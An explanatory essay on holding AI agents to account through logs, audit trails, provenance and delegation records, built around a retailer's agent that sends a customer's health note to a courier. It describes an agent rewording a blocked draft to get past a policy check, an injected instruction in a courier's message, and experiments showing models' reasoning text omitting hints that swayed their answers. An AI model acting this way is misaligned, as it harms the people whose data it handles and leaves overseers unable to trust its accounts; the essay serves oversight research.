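# Records and accountability: logs, audit trails and traceability in holding AI systems to account

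## What does it mean to give account, and what part do records play?

Accountability is the obligation to answer to someone for what one has done. A minister answers to parliament and a surgeon to a disciplinary tribunal, and both rely largely on written records such as minutes, letters and case notes. People now demand the same of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially AI agents, which use software tools to take actions such as sending mail or changing files, often without a person approving each step. Because nobody watches most of those steps, anyone who later wants to know what an agent did depends heavily on its log, a time-ordered list of events that software records automatically as the system runs.

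Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. A courier firm asks for a customer's delivery address. The agent reads the customer's whole record and replies with the address, the customer's payment history and a note about a health condition. The courier should have received only the address. Nobody at the retailer saw the email before the agent sent it.

Several people and firms may now owe someone an answer, and asking who is accountable is only useful if we also ask to whom. The employee who connected the agent to the customer database may owe an answer to a manager, the firm that built the agent may owe one to the retailer, and the retailer may owe one to the customer and perhaps to a data protection regulator. Some people would also ask the agent itself for an answer.

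### Actor and forum

Writers on AI have mostly borrowed their definition of accountability from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a single person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens breaks the definition into seven elements, and a relationship must have all of them to count as accountability. The email case contains at least two such relationships, which satisfy the elements to different degrees.

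| Element | Managers question the team that runs the agent | The customer questions the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A relationship between actor and forum | The team is the actor, its managers are the forum | The retailer is the actor, the customer is the forum |
| An obligation on the actor | Comes with the job | Has to come from law, from the retailer's own terms or from public pressure |
| Explanation and justification | How the health note got into the email, and why the agent could read it at all | The same; an apology alone does not count |
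| Conduct | What the agent did and how the team had set it up | How the retailer handled the customer's data |
| The forum can pose questions | Managers can call a meeting and open the log | The customer can write a letter, and cannot open the log |
| The forum can pass judgement | Managers decide whether the team broke company rules | The customer can conclude that the retailer did wrong, and say so publicly |
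| The actor may face consequences | Discipline for staff, new limits on the agent | Lost custom, bad publicity, damages if a court orders them |

In practice these elements unfold in three stages. First the actor informs the forum about what happened. Then the forum questions the actor, testing whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally the forum judges, and consequences may follow. Records matter most in the first two stages, where they supply the facts and let the forum check the actor's answers. Judging also requires a standard. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, makes the standard a separate component of accountability. To judge the email, the retailer's managers need both the log and a rule about who may receive a customer's health data.

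Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because the possibility of a sanction, whether or not the forum imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The word "consequences" is deliberately broad enough to cover ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress, and cases in which one body exposes a fault and another acts on it. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) agrees with Bovens and adds a further step for AI, an update to the system. This step matters more for software than for officials, because an official may behave differently after one bad hearing without further instruction, whereas the retailer's agent will probably go on attaching health notes until someone changes it.

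Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, the relationship just described, from accountability as a virtue, where "accountable" is a term of praise for officials or firms that behave openly and fairly. The virtue is very hard to define. Between 2001 and 2006, the word "accountability" appeared in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress, including a Syria Accountability Act, and most of those bills hardly used it again. A retailer that advertises "accountable AI" in the virtue sense has not told its customers whom it will answer to. The mechanism is more useful for thinking about records because an outsider can check whether it exists.

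### Openness and control

Suppose the retailer responds to the incident by publishing its agent's logs with the names removed. Anyone can now read them, but nobody has the job of doing so, the retailer has no duty to answer questions about them, and there need be no consequences if they look bad. This is why Bovens counts transparency as a prerequisite for accountability rather than accountability itself. Open information may give a forum what it needs, but no specific forum necessarily scrutinizes it.

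Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, report a finer scale, taken from Fox's review of how human institutions behave. Access to existing information gives only "opaque" transparency. When outsiders can demand explanations, they get new information and a soft form of accountability. The hard form requires the power to sanction or to compensate. A published log is at the lowest level of this scale, and a customer who gets a substantive answer to a question is one level up.

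So records can be complete and public while accountability is absent. Whether accountability can exist without records is a separate dispute. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes the strict view that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable.

Accountability is also narrower than control, though people confuse the two. The retailer can switch the agent off a minute after hearing about the email, without asking why it happened. That power is useful, but nobody has explained anything. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Direct orders and financial incentives also steer conduct, but they involve no procedure in which the actor must explain itself.

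### A count and a story

The word "account" can mean a count, as in bookkeeping, or a story about what the count contains. Dubnick (2014), in *Accountability as a Cultural Keyword*, traces "accountable" to the Old French *aconter*, to count or reckon, and before that to the Latin *computare*. Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, find both meanings in accounting, where bookkeepers list possessions and debts and explain the list to someone they owe an explanation.

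The usual historical example is the Domesday survey of England. According to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Domesday Book*, William the Conqueror ordered it at Christmas 1085, and commissioners spent the following year holding sworn inquests in local courts. They asked fixed questions about each property, including the manor's name, who had held it in King Edward's time, who held it then, and how many ploughs, mills and fisheries it had.

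Baxter's *How and why was Domesday made?* reconstructs how the Domesday survey was carried out, partly by inference, since no contemporary document describes the process in detail. Barons came to have their holdings written down because they could forfeit land they failed to account for, and because an entry helped to secure their title. A second set of commissioners, who were strangers to the district, then followed the first to find fault with the survey and report the guilty to the king. Jurors confirmed or contested the entries under oath at crowded meetings of the shire courts. The commissioners rarely settled these disputes. They had the testimony written down and moved on, and in one Berkshire case the jurors declined to give judgement and left the matter to the king. The survey therefore involved informing, questioning and judging, with different people responsible for each.

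A tax inquiry that ran alongside the survey linked counting and explaining even more closely. For each district the clerks recorded the total land, the exempt land, the land whose tax was paid and the land whose tax was still owed. The total less the exempt land should have equalled the land whose tax was paid. Where it did not, the clerks had to explain the difference through arrears or allowances for the tax collectors.

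Bovens and colleagues go further and trace the word itself to Domesday, as a translation of a French phrase. That is doubtful, since Domesday Book is in Latin. The survey is still good evidence for the practice of demanding accounts.

In the email case, the log is the count. It might record a database query at 10:02 and an email sent to the courier's address at 10:03. Neither entry shows why a health note went into a reply about a delivery, or whether anyone weighed that risk before giving the agent access. A person has to explain that, but the entries limit which explanations are credible. If the team says the agent read only the address field, and the 10:02 entry shows a query for the full record, the team has to give a different explanation.

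### Who may ask, and on what ground

William questioned the barons as the king from whom they held their land. Later, the barons also demanded answers from the king. Kun takes the Magna Carta of 1215 as a model for AI. Under it, the barons were to choose twenty-five of their number, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king or the chief justice and claim redress, backed by military force. The barons demanded answers because the king's acts affected them, not because they had hired him.

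Bovens and colleagues take from Mulgan, a scholar of public accountability, a distinction between two grounds for demanding an account: ownership, and affected rights and interests. Ownership belongs to those the actor works for, so citizens can question their representatives, and representatives can question the civil servants under them. On the second ground, someone whose river a factory pollutes may demand an answer from the factory without owning a share in it. In the email case, the retailer has the first ground because the agent acts for it, and it can stop or correct the agent. The customer has only the second ground and no authority over the agent.

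*Democratic accountability* also distinguishes between people who are owed an account because they delegated a power and people who are owed one because its use affects them. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an introduction to that field, warns against conflating these two grounds. The people who delegated a power may not be the people who suffer from its use. It is also harder to establish that someone was affected, because claimants must show that the decision made them worse off, which requires agreement about causes.

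The retailer can read its own log without proving anything to anyone. The customer's ground for demanding an account depends most on that record but gives no right to see it. The customer may have to show that the email went out, that it contained the health note and that it caused some harm, and the best evidence for the first two points is on the retailer's servers. Without that evidence, the customer may not even know that there is a question to ask.

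Neither of these grounds applies to courts, which can act on a complaint or, in some systems, on their own initiative, and are supposed to be impartial between the parties. For an affected party with no power of its own, persuading a court to ask the questions may be the only practical way to get answers.

### Can the AI system be the one that answers?

Most writing on AI accountability treats people as the actors who give account. In *No One to Blame* (2026), which follows Wieringa's adaptation of Bovens, developers and users explain a system's design, use and outcomes to forums such as regulators. Kun's forum likewise questions a responsible party about the AI. Cranefield and Oren say this treats AI systems as objects of accountability, whose behaviour humans track, justify or constrain. They propose another role for AI systems, as participants that give accounts, demand them from other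 agents and improve as a result.

Cranefield and Oren illustrate this with a fictional earthquake relief operation. A supply robot delivers hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator asks the robot why it did not take the direct route, and learns that a rescue robot with higher priority was in the way. When the operator asks about the further delay, the robot answers that it met an obstacle that was not on the map. The operator then asks why it had not requested a new aerial survey, and learns that robots could do so only if their map was at least a day old. This one was two hours old, so the operator cuts the threshold to one hour. The questions led the operator to a rule that a bare list of the robot's positions would not have revealed. Cranefield and Oren offer the scenario as part of a research agenda, without a working system behind it.

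The participant view covers the first two stages reasonably well for the retailer's agent, which can supply information and answer follow-up questions, though its answers may be of little value. The view fits the third stage much less well. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions, but this assumes that its designers have given it something to lose. When the retailer reconfigures its email agent, it is repairing a tool, and the customer's compensation still has to come from somebody with money.

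*Follow the Norm* (2026) also argues that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their human-like behaviour encourages users to treat them as accountable persons. In practice, the customer could easily mistake the agent's fluent apology for an answer from the retailer.

Keeping people in the role of actor raises an old difficulty that Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Here, one firm built the agent, someone at the retailer wrote its instructions, and someone else gave it access to the database. One response is to hold the organisation to account as a whole. This suits the customer, who can go to the retailer without knowing who set which permission. But the retailer does need to know this to divide blame fairly among individuals, so it needs records that connect the email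 to particular people.

### The vocabulary of records

The terms for such records are loose, and their meanings vary by field. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and the lines for 10:02 and 10:03 would meet that definition. NIST's definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, since the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its result.

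For accountability, an audit trail also has to serve people other than its keeper. Its records are linked to one another and protected well enough for an outsider to check what happened. A log that the retailer's staff can edit at will is not an audit trail.

A trace is any surviving evidence of what a system did, whether or not anyone meant to record it. The copy of the email in the courier's inbox is a trace that the retailer cannot quietly delete. Cranefield and Oren use the word more narrowly, for information an agent deliberately keeps about a task in case it has to explain itself later.

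Provenance is the record of the inputs, components and instructions that led to an action or output. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which deals with the social network's recommendation system, credits Singh, Cobbe and Norval with the idea of "decision provenance", which covers a decision's inputs, nature and onward effects across all the components and organisations involved. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) describes provenance for AI agents as a graph that runs from the user's goal through planning steps, tool calls and approvals to the final action. A graph of the retailer's email would connect the health note to a database field, the field to a query, and the query to the courier's message and the retailer's standing instructions.

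Provenance is something one can store, while traceability is a property a system has when people can follow its actions back to their origins and to those responsible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) sets out how official definitions vary in how far back they reach. An international software standard defines traceability only as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and a test. A shared reference number on the query and the email would go some way towards meeting that definition. A NIST design principle calls for the ability to trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf the system took it, which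 leads to somebody who can answer for the action.

Auditability is broader still. A system is auditable when it produces enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to judge whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out the principle that authorised parties must always be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did. It ties this principle to tamper-evidence, which lets a reader detect later changes to a record but does not prevent them. Much depends on who is authorised. The retailer can authorise itself, but the customer whose health note went to the courier has no such standing until the retailer, a law or a court grants it.

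## What must a record contain before anyone can judge what an AI agent did?

The retailer's log records a database query at 10:02 and an email at 10:03. Much more happened during that run, and whether any record of it survives depends on how the agent's builders set it up. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a loop in which it plans a step, acts by using a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. A language model does the planning, but it produces only text. A program around the model, the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. Other software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and to aids such as a memory. The model doesn't keep a log, so another program must have written any record of the run.

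The full run might have gone as follows. The agent read the courier's message and checked the sender against a list of delivery partners. It asked a second agent to look up the customer. That agent queried the order database, got no answer in time, repeated the query and then fetched the customer's whole record. The first agent read the shipping policy, saved a draft reply, sent it and closed the enquiry. No single program could see everything about all ten actions.

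### Where records arise

| Event | What a useful entry contains | Software that can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Who gave it, when, and in what words | The application the employee used, or the harness |
| Context | All the text the model received before it acted, and the model's version | The harness |
| Tool call | The tool and the exact request | The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools |
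| Result | The data or error that came back | The harness, and the tool's own server |
| Retry | The failed attempt, and what changed afterwards | The harness |
| Approval | Who decided, when, about which action, and what they decided | The checkpoint in the harness where the run waits for a person |
| Hand-off | Which agent passed which task to which, and with what permissions | The program that coordinates the agents, or a gateway they share |

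The context matters because it can change who is responsible. Suppose the retailer's standing instructions are to give couriers only an address. If that instruction was in the model's context, the model failed to follow it. If the harness had dropped it to make room for a long customer record, whoever designed the harness is at fault. An investigator who has only the instruction and the finished email cannot tell which happened.

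The harness is the best place to record most of a run, but it can log only what passes through it. When the order database did not respond in time, the harness could log the missing response, but only the database's own log could show whether the query had run. This hardly matters for a query, but it matters for an email, because a harness that gets no response from the email server and tries again may send the same message twice and log only one success.

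Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Most of the logging designs they compared put the recording code inside the agent's own software, where it can link each action to a task. A smaller group intercepts activity from outside. One such tool, AgentSight, monitors the agent's encrypted network traffic and its effects on the operating system, so it can detect actions that the agent's own code does not report. But a query recorded from outside isn't linked to its task, so someone has to match the two afterwards. Only a few designs record from both inside and outside.

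### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive what a record needs from the verdict an auditor has to reach. They divide that verdict into five parts. Each part depends on a different property of the record, and they call these properties dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Part of the verdict it supports | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | It shows that a query took place but not what the agent asked for or received |
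| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances in which it acted | It leaves out failed attempts, approvals and hand-offs |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule | It lacks a fact that the rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the agent that made the call but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | How far the auditor can trust the rest | Staff could have edited it without anyone noticing |

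Each of these can fail without the others failing, although they also depend on one another. Nobody can check whether the agent followed a rule if the log omits the relevant actions, and no part of the verdict is reliable if whoever keeps the log could have rewritten it.

Lifecycle coverage, the least intuitive of the five, is the extent to which a record covers every phase of an agent's work. Suppose that in the email case a policy check had blocked the first draft, the agent had reworded it, and an employee had approved the new version. If the log showed only the sending, an auditor would see no sign of the block and could not tell whether the agent had fixed the problem or found a wording that got past the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the record covers and the amount of activity in the missing ones, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have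 missed a single step or a thousand. They leave open how to tell, when a log contains no approval phase, whether no approval took place or nobody recorded it. Markers at the start and end of every phase might settle this.

Nian and colleagues argue that five dimensions are enough because the verdict has five parts, though they admit that this is not a formal proof. Their reasoning also means that the list of dimensions is only as complete as the verdict, which has no place for the justification that Bovens requires. An auditor could fill in all five parts for the retailer's email without learning why the health note was in it.

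### The email log in numbers

Action recoverability has two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all. Suppose the retailer's log has entries for eight of the ten actions and misses the hand-off and the failed first query:

coverage = 8 / 10 = 0.8

Fidelity is the share of the necessary fields that survive in an entry, averaged over the entries that exist. Suppose each entry needs five fields: the time, the tool, the exact request, the result and the approval (which could simply read "none required"). The harness never writes the approval field, so every entry has four of its five:

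fidelity = (8 × 4) / (8 × 5) = 32 / 40 = 0.8

Neither coverage nor fidelity means much alone, even when both are fairly high. Fidelity ignores any action without an entry, so the retailer could raise the fidelity of an uneven log by deleting its sparsest entries, although this would lower coverage. Over all ten actions, the log holds 32 of the 50 fields an auditor would need, or 0.64.

The figures also don't show which actions are missing. Here, one of them is the hand-off, the only event that connects the second agent's query to the first agent's task. If the log were instead missing the reading of the shipping policy, it would score the same but hinder an inquiry much less. Nian and colleagues leave each organisation to decide what score is good enough, and offer no method for deciding.

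### When the log cannot settle the question

Suppose the retailer requires a person to approve any email to an outside address. We know the agent broke this rule because nobody at the retailer saw the email before it went out. But the log cannot show the breach, because it records only the message, the recipient and the time, and an approved email would have left the same entry.

Nian and colleagues therefore allow three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that a rule is undecidable from a record if any field needed to decide it is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule. The proof takes a few lines, since deciding a rule requires every necessary field to appear somewhere among the relevant entries. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep, but its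 practical consequences are considerable.

More logging in the same format does not help. If the retailer logged all ten actions, coverage would rise to 1, but the rule would still be undecidable, even after a million runs. The same gap affects every other rule that depends on approval, such as rules about large refunds or deleted accounts. Whoever designs the format therefore decides in advance which rules can be checked later. The fix can be small. The log could record the approval in the email's own entry or in a separate entry that identifies the email. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, that audit logs capture the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the decision. The requirement covers security-critical actions that an agent takes proactively, and applying it to outgoing email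 would make the retailer's rule decidable.

Leaving an action out of a log causes a different problem from leaving out a field. Suppose an agent must never fetch payment data to answer a courier. One entry showing such a query proves a breach. But if the log records only eight of the agent's ten actions, it can't prove compliance even if all eight followed the rule, because either missing action could be a breach.

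All of this applies to rules that a machine can check, which Nian and colleagues call structural policies. The term excludes rules that need interpretation, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. Labels in the log can make some rules of this kind checkable. If the log labels each piece of data by type and each recipient as internal or external, software can check a rule against sending health data to couriers. Someone still has to apply the labels correctly, and labels can't show whether a courier needed to know that a customer cannot manage stairs.

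"Undecidable" also means undecidable from the log alone. The retailer's managers can ask the staff on duty whether anyone approved the email, and they can add the missing field to future entries, but the customer can do neither. If the customer has to prove that the retailer broke its own rule, an undecidable log protects the retailer as well as one showing that it complied. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can similarly satisfy the letter of a legal logging duty without supporting the finding that an overseer has to make.

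### From a list to a graph

Even with a complete list of entries, the reader has to work out how the events are connected. The email followed the query by a minute, but that does not establish that the health note came from that query. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that the trail it proposes can verify the order of events without showing that one caused another.

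The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has one for recording such connections, called PROV. PROV has three core classes, described in *PROV-AGENT* (2025), which adapts the standard to AI workflows. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. "Agent" therefore has a broader meaning in PROV than in "AI agent", and includes the retailer's employees.

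In the email case, the entities include the customer's record, the courier's message, the standing instructions, the draft and the email itself. The activities are the query, the drafting and the sending. The query retrieved the customer's record. The drafting used that record, the courier's message and the standing instructions to generate the draft, and the sending used the draft to generate the email. The second agent ran the query on behalf of the first agent, which drafted and sent the reply on behalf of the employee who had set it to work. Someone tracing the health note back through these links can see who was responsible for each activity.

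The links differ in how much they prove. *PROV-AGENT* builds on PROV, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) examines each relation that AI agents require. "Use", "generate" and "derive" keep their PROV meanings, while "trigger" and "depend on" need stronger ones. "Support" and "contradict" are new, since they hold between a claim and its evidence, and establishing them means comparing the contents of the two. Software can automatically record that a query generated a result, but whether a document supports an agent's conclusion is a matter of interpretation. A graph that includes such links therefore mixes observations with judgements.

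Recording that a language model "used" some text establishes less than it seems to. The harness can log that the whole customer record was in the model's context when the model wrote the reply, but it can't directly record which parts influenced the wording. The health note's influence is easy to trace because the note reappears in the email. If a phrase in the courier's message made the model more forthcoming, that influence would leave no such trace.

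### Who gave the agent its task?

A record of where the data came from does not necessarily show where the authority came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-layer chain of authority: a human user, the organisation that operates the agent, a main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. In the email case, these are the employee who assigned the task, the retailer that configured the agent and set its permissions, the correspondence agent, the lookup agent, and the customer database. In a well-designed system, no layer passes on more authority than it received.

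Surapani and colleagues keep this delegation graph separate from the provenance graph. The courier's message set off the run, so it belongs in the provenance graph as a source of content. The courier itself had no authority over the agent, so it doesn't belong in the delegation graph. If the message had contained the sentence "please include everything you have on file", and the model had treated it as an instruction, a reviewer would need the provenance graph to see where the instruction came from and the delegation graph to see that the courier had no right to give it.

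Surapani and colleagues put the people whose data an agent handles, including the customer, in the scheme's top layer with the agent's users, and say they should be able to contest what the agent did. But in an ordinary log of the run, the customer appears only as the subject of a database record.

Ordinary logs may not identify which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this for any log without a field for delegation, meaning a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. Suppose the retailer's shipping manager has told the agent to answer couriers, and the finance manager has told the same agent to chase disputed payments. During one morning the agent reads an order, reads a payment history, emails a courier and emails a bank. The log can't show whether the agent read the payment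 history for the shipping manager's task or the finance manager's, because its entries would be the same either way. Mishra and Sharad illustrate the proof with six events divided between delegations in two ways. The illustration has a slip, since both divisions assign the same three events to the same delegation, but the proof does not rely on the illustration.

As in the undecidability result, different facts would have produced the same record, and here the missing fact determines which manager is accountable.

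Mishra and Sharad consider a task number on every entry insufficient. A second agent running on other software may start its own numbering, repeated attempts may give one task several numbers, and a plain number cannot show that one delegation grew out of another. The record also has to distinguish an action that nobody delegated from one whose number went missing. They propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches the delegation to each call as it is made, along with the earlier delegations it grew out of. A task number would probably be enough for a small firm with one agent doing one job at a time, but the gateway becomes necessary once agents share tools and hand work to one another.

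If a hidden instruction in a document tricks the agent, their gateway's log still assigns the resulting action to the task the agent was working on. The manager who set that task then knows which actions to explain, but an inquiry must still establish whether anyone intended them.

### Reasons, earlier decisions and people

Cranefield and Oren propose that an agent record more than its actions, including the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the options it considered, the one it chose and why, and the results it observed. In the email case, such a record would show whether the agent ever considered replying with the address alone. This suits software that chooses from an explicit set of plans. A language model may reply without setting out any alternatives, and then the nearest equivalent is its reasoning text, whose reliability is a separate problem. *Reasoning Provenance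 for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that software has to capture an agent's reasoning as structured data during the run, because nobody can in general reconstruct it faithfully from the program's saved states. Wang and colleagues describe a tool, Watson, that infers candidate reasoning after the fact from an agent's inputs and outputs, but they point out that the agent never emitted that reasoning.

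Cranefield and Oren do not think there is a provably right answer to how much an agent should record. The actor and the forum may disagree about what is relevant, and an agent working on several tasks at once may mix different people's private information in one record. Cranefield and Oren suggest that organisations may have to set rules for this.

Other questions about the email concern decisions made long before 10:02, such as letting the agent read whole customer records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* follows a model from the choice of training data to its operation. Its main example is a fictional bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with which prompt templates and settings, who had approved the deployment, and whether anyone had made emergency changes. In many organisations,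 the answers are spread across configuration files, experiment records and email threads.

The proposal records human decisions in the same trail as technical events. These decisions are approvals, waivers that permit a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose, and attestations about matters such as licences or completed tests. Each entry names the person who made the decision and gives its reason and scope. Nian and colleagues object that the trail covers the model's life but not an agent's run, with its tool calls, retries and hand-offs. The retailer would need both kinds of record, linked by a shared deployment identifier, so that an investigator could work back from the email to the person who had approved the agent's access.

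A third group of gaps concerns the people working alongside the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures, because these arise when people are unclear about who is in charge, fail to oversee the system, or do not repair a misunderstanding. It proposes a format that records transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, points of human oversight, attempts to repair mistakes, signs that person and system understood each other, and who owned the final decision.

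Comparing the agent's declared role with its actual one would be useful in the email case. The retailer may describe its agent as a drafting assistant when staff have long let it send replies unread. Each email in the log would look normal, and the failure would be the habit of sending them unread. An approval field has a similar limit, since it can show that an employee clicked "approve" but not that they read the message. Support for the new format is thin so far, consisting of an invented hiring process and one public dispute about an airline's chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Neither shows that office staff would fill in such a record accurately.

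Every addition to the record also increases the privacy risk. If the log keeps the full result of the 10:02 query, the retailer has a second copy of the health note to protect. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* suggests logging redacted summaries and hashes (short codes computed from a text), with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of the email matches the original, but if no copy survives, the hash does not reveal what the email contained.

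### What deployed agents log today

Nobody has published a count of how many working agents keep which records. The best general evidence is the review by Wang and colleagues, which covers research designs rather than commercial products. Most designs record inputs, outputs, times and costs. Fewer record hand-offs between agents, the reasoning behind an action or the permissions that allowed it. A log can capture a request and its result as they pass, but the system must be designed to expose permissions and reasons. An agent's log can therefore contain thousands of detailed entries without showing under what authority the agent acted.

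Common practice builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data from running software. It records each timed step, such as a model call, as a "span" and links the spans that belong to one request. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a span for a call to an outside service need not identify the human objective behind the call, the policy decision that allowed it, or the authority the agent was using. The standard lets developers add these details but doesn't require them.

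Two accounts from inside organisations cover systems that serve their developers well but, as described, would not directly show an outsider who was involved in a particular request. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents for monitoring computer operations, built on OpenTelemetry. Its developers can trace a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or routing decision that produced it. But each agent writes its own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a company that installed a tracing tool to find errors and to prepare for European law. The tool records use by customer organisation and does not identify the individual who checked a result. Identifying that person would mean changing how users log in, and might conflict with the checkers' privacy.

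Broader judgements are harder to assess. Surapani and colleagues, drawing on 89 sources, conclude that few documented deployments reliably let people trace every consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. But companies may keep better records than they publish. Nian and colleagues write that most deployed systems don't make it possible to establish with confidence what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible. But their main measurement is a scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical.

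Those findings are security flaws, and about 64 per cent concern tool functions that accept input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the scan does not measure auditability directly, but argue that insecure systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. The inference is reasonable but loose, because the number of such flaws in a project does not determine whether it keeps a good log. Raw counts from this kind of scanner also need care. When the same team scanned another agent platform, OpenClaw, a later version of the tool automatically classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. The 617 findings are evidence of how securely people write agent software, but only weak evidence of what that software records.

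Their evidence that better logging is practical is more direct. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call before it runs, and records the tool, the full request, the output, the time and the decision to allow or block the call. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to leave out the approval field. Aegis records delegation less completely. It captures the agent that made the call and the session it belonged to, but only part of the chain above them. With such a log, the retailer could quickly establish which agent had fetched the health note, but might still have to ask around to find out whose task it was working on.

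## Can an AI system's own explanation take the place of a record?

The retailer's managers see in the log that their agent sent a health note to a courier, and they want to know why. They can ask the agent, and it will reply within seconds, in clear prose and probably with an apology. But the reliability of its explanation depends on how the system produced it.

The harness writes the log. The model writes the reasoning text before it acts, and here that text might include "The courier should know that this customer cannot manage stairs." It writes the explanation after the email has gone, and only if somebody asks for one. The reasoning text and the explanation look much alike on a screen, and people easily take either for a record of what happened inside the system.

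Storing the reasoning text in the log adds to the confusion. The stored copy is good evidence that the model wrote those words at 10:02, but it doesn't show whether they correctly describe why the email came out as it did.

### The case for asking the model

The best argument for the model's own account is that it is the only source of reasons in the system. Suppose the agent attached the health note because the parcel was heavy and the customer's building had stairs. The log entries could be the same as if it had attached everything it found, but the two failures would need different fixes. If the reasoning text mentioned the stairs, the managers would have a possible cause to investigate.

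Reasoning text also sometimes helps a language model reach its answer. The model solves a long problem by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person uses scratch paper. If it could not have reached the answer without those steps, they must contain some information about how it got there. Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it matches the process that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Google counts monitoring its models' reasoning text among its most effective techniques for overseeing them, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* (2026).

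Questioning the robot worked well in Cranefield and Oren's earthquake story because it had an explicit rule about the age of maps and cited the rule it had actually followed. A language model usually has no such rule to look up. It generates an explanation the same way it generates other text, and it can give a plausible reason for attaching a health note whether or not that reason played any part.

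People's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Courts still hear witnesses, but they compare the testimony with documents. An AI system's explanation should be checked at least as carefully, and recent experiments give some idea of how often it would fail that check.

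### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can test a model's explanation by introducing a known influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and this and similar biases cut their accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning defended the chosen option on its merits, and only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

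The best-known version, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), came from the AI company Anthropic and tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked each question twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning text acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the result as less than 20 per cent, which fits many of the individual hints but not these averages.

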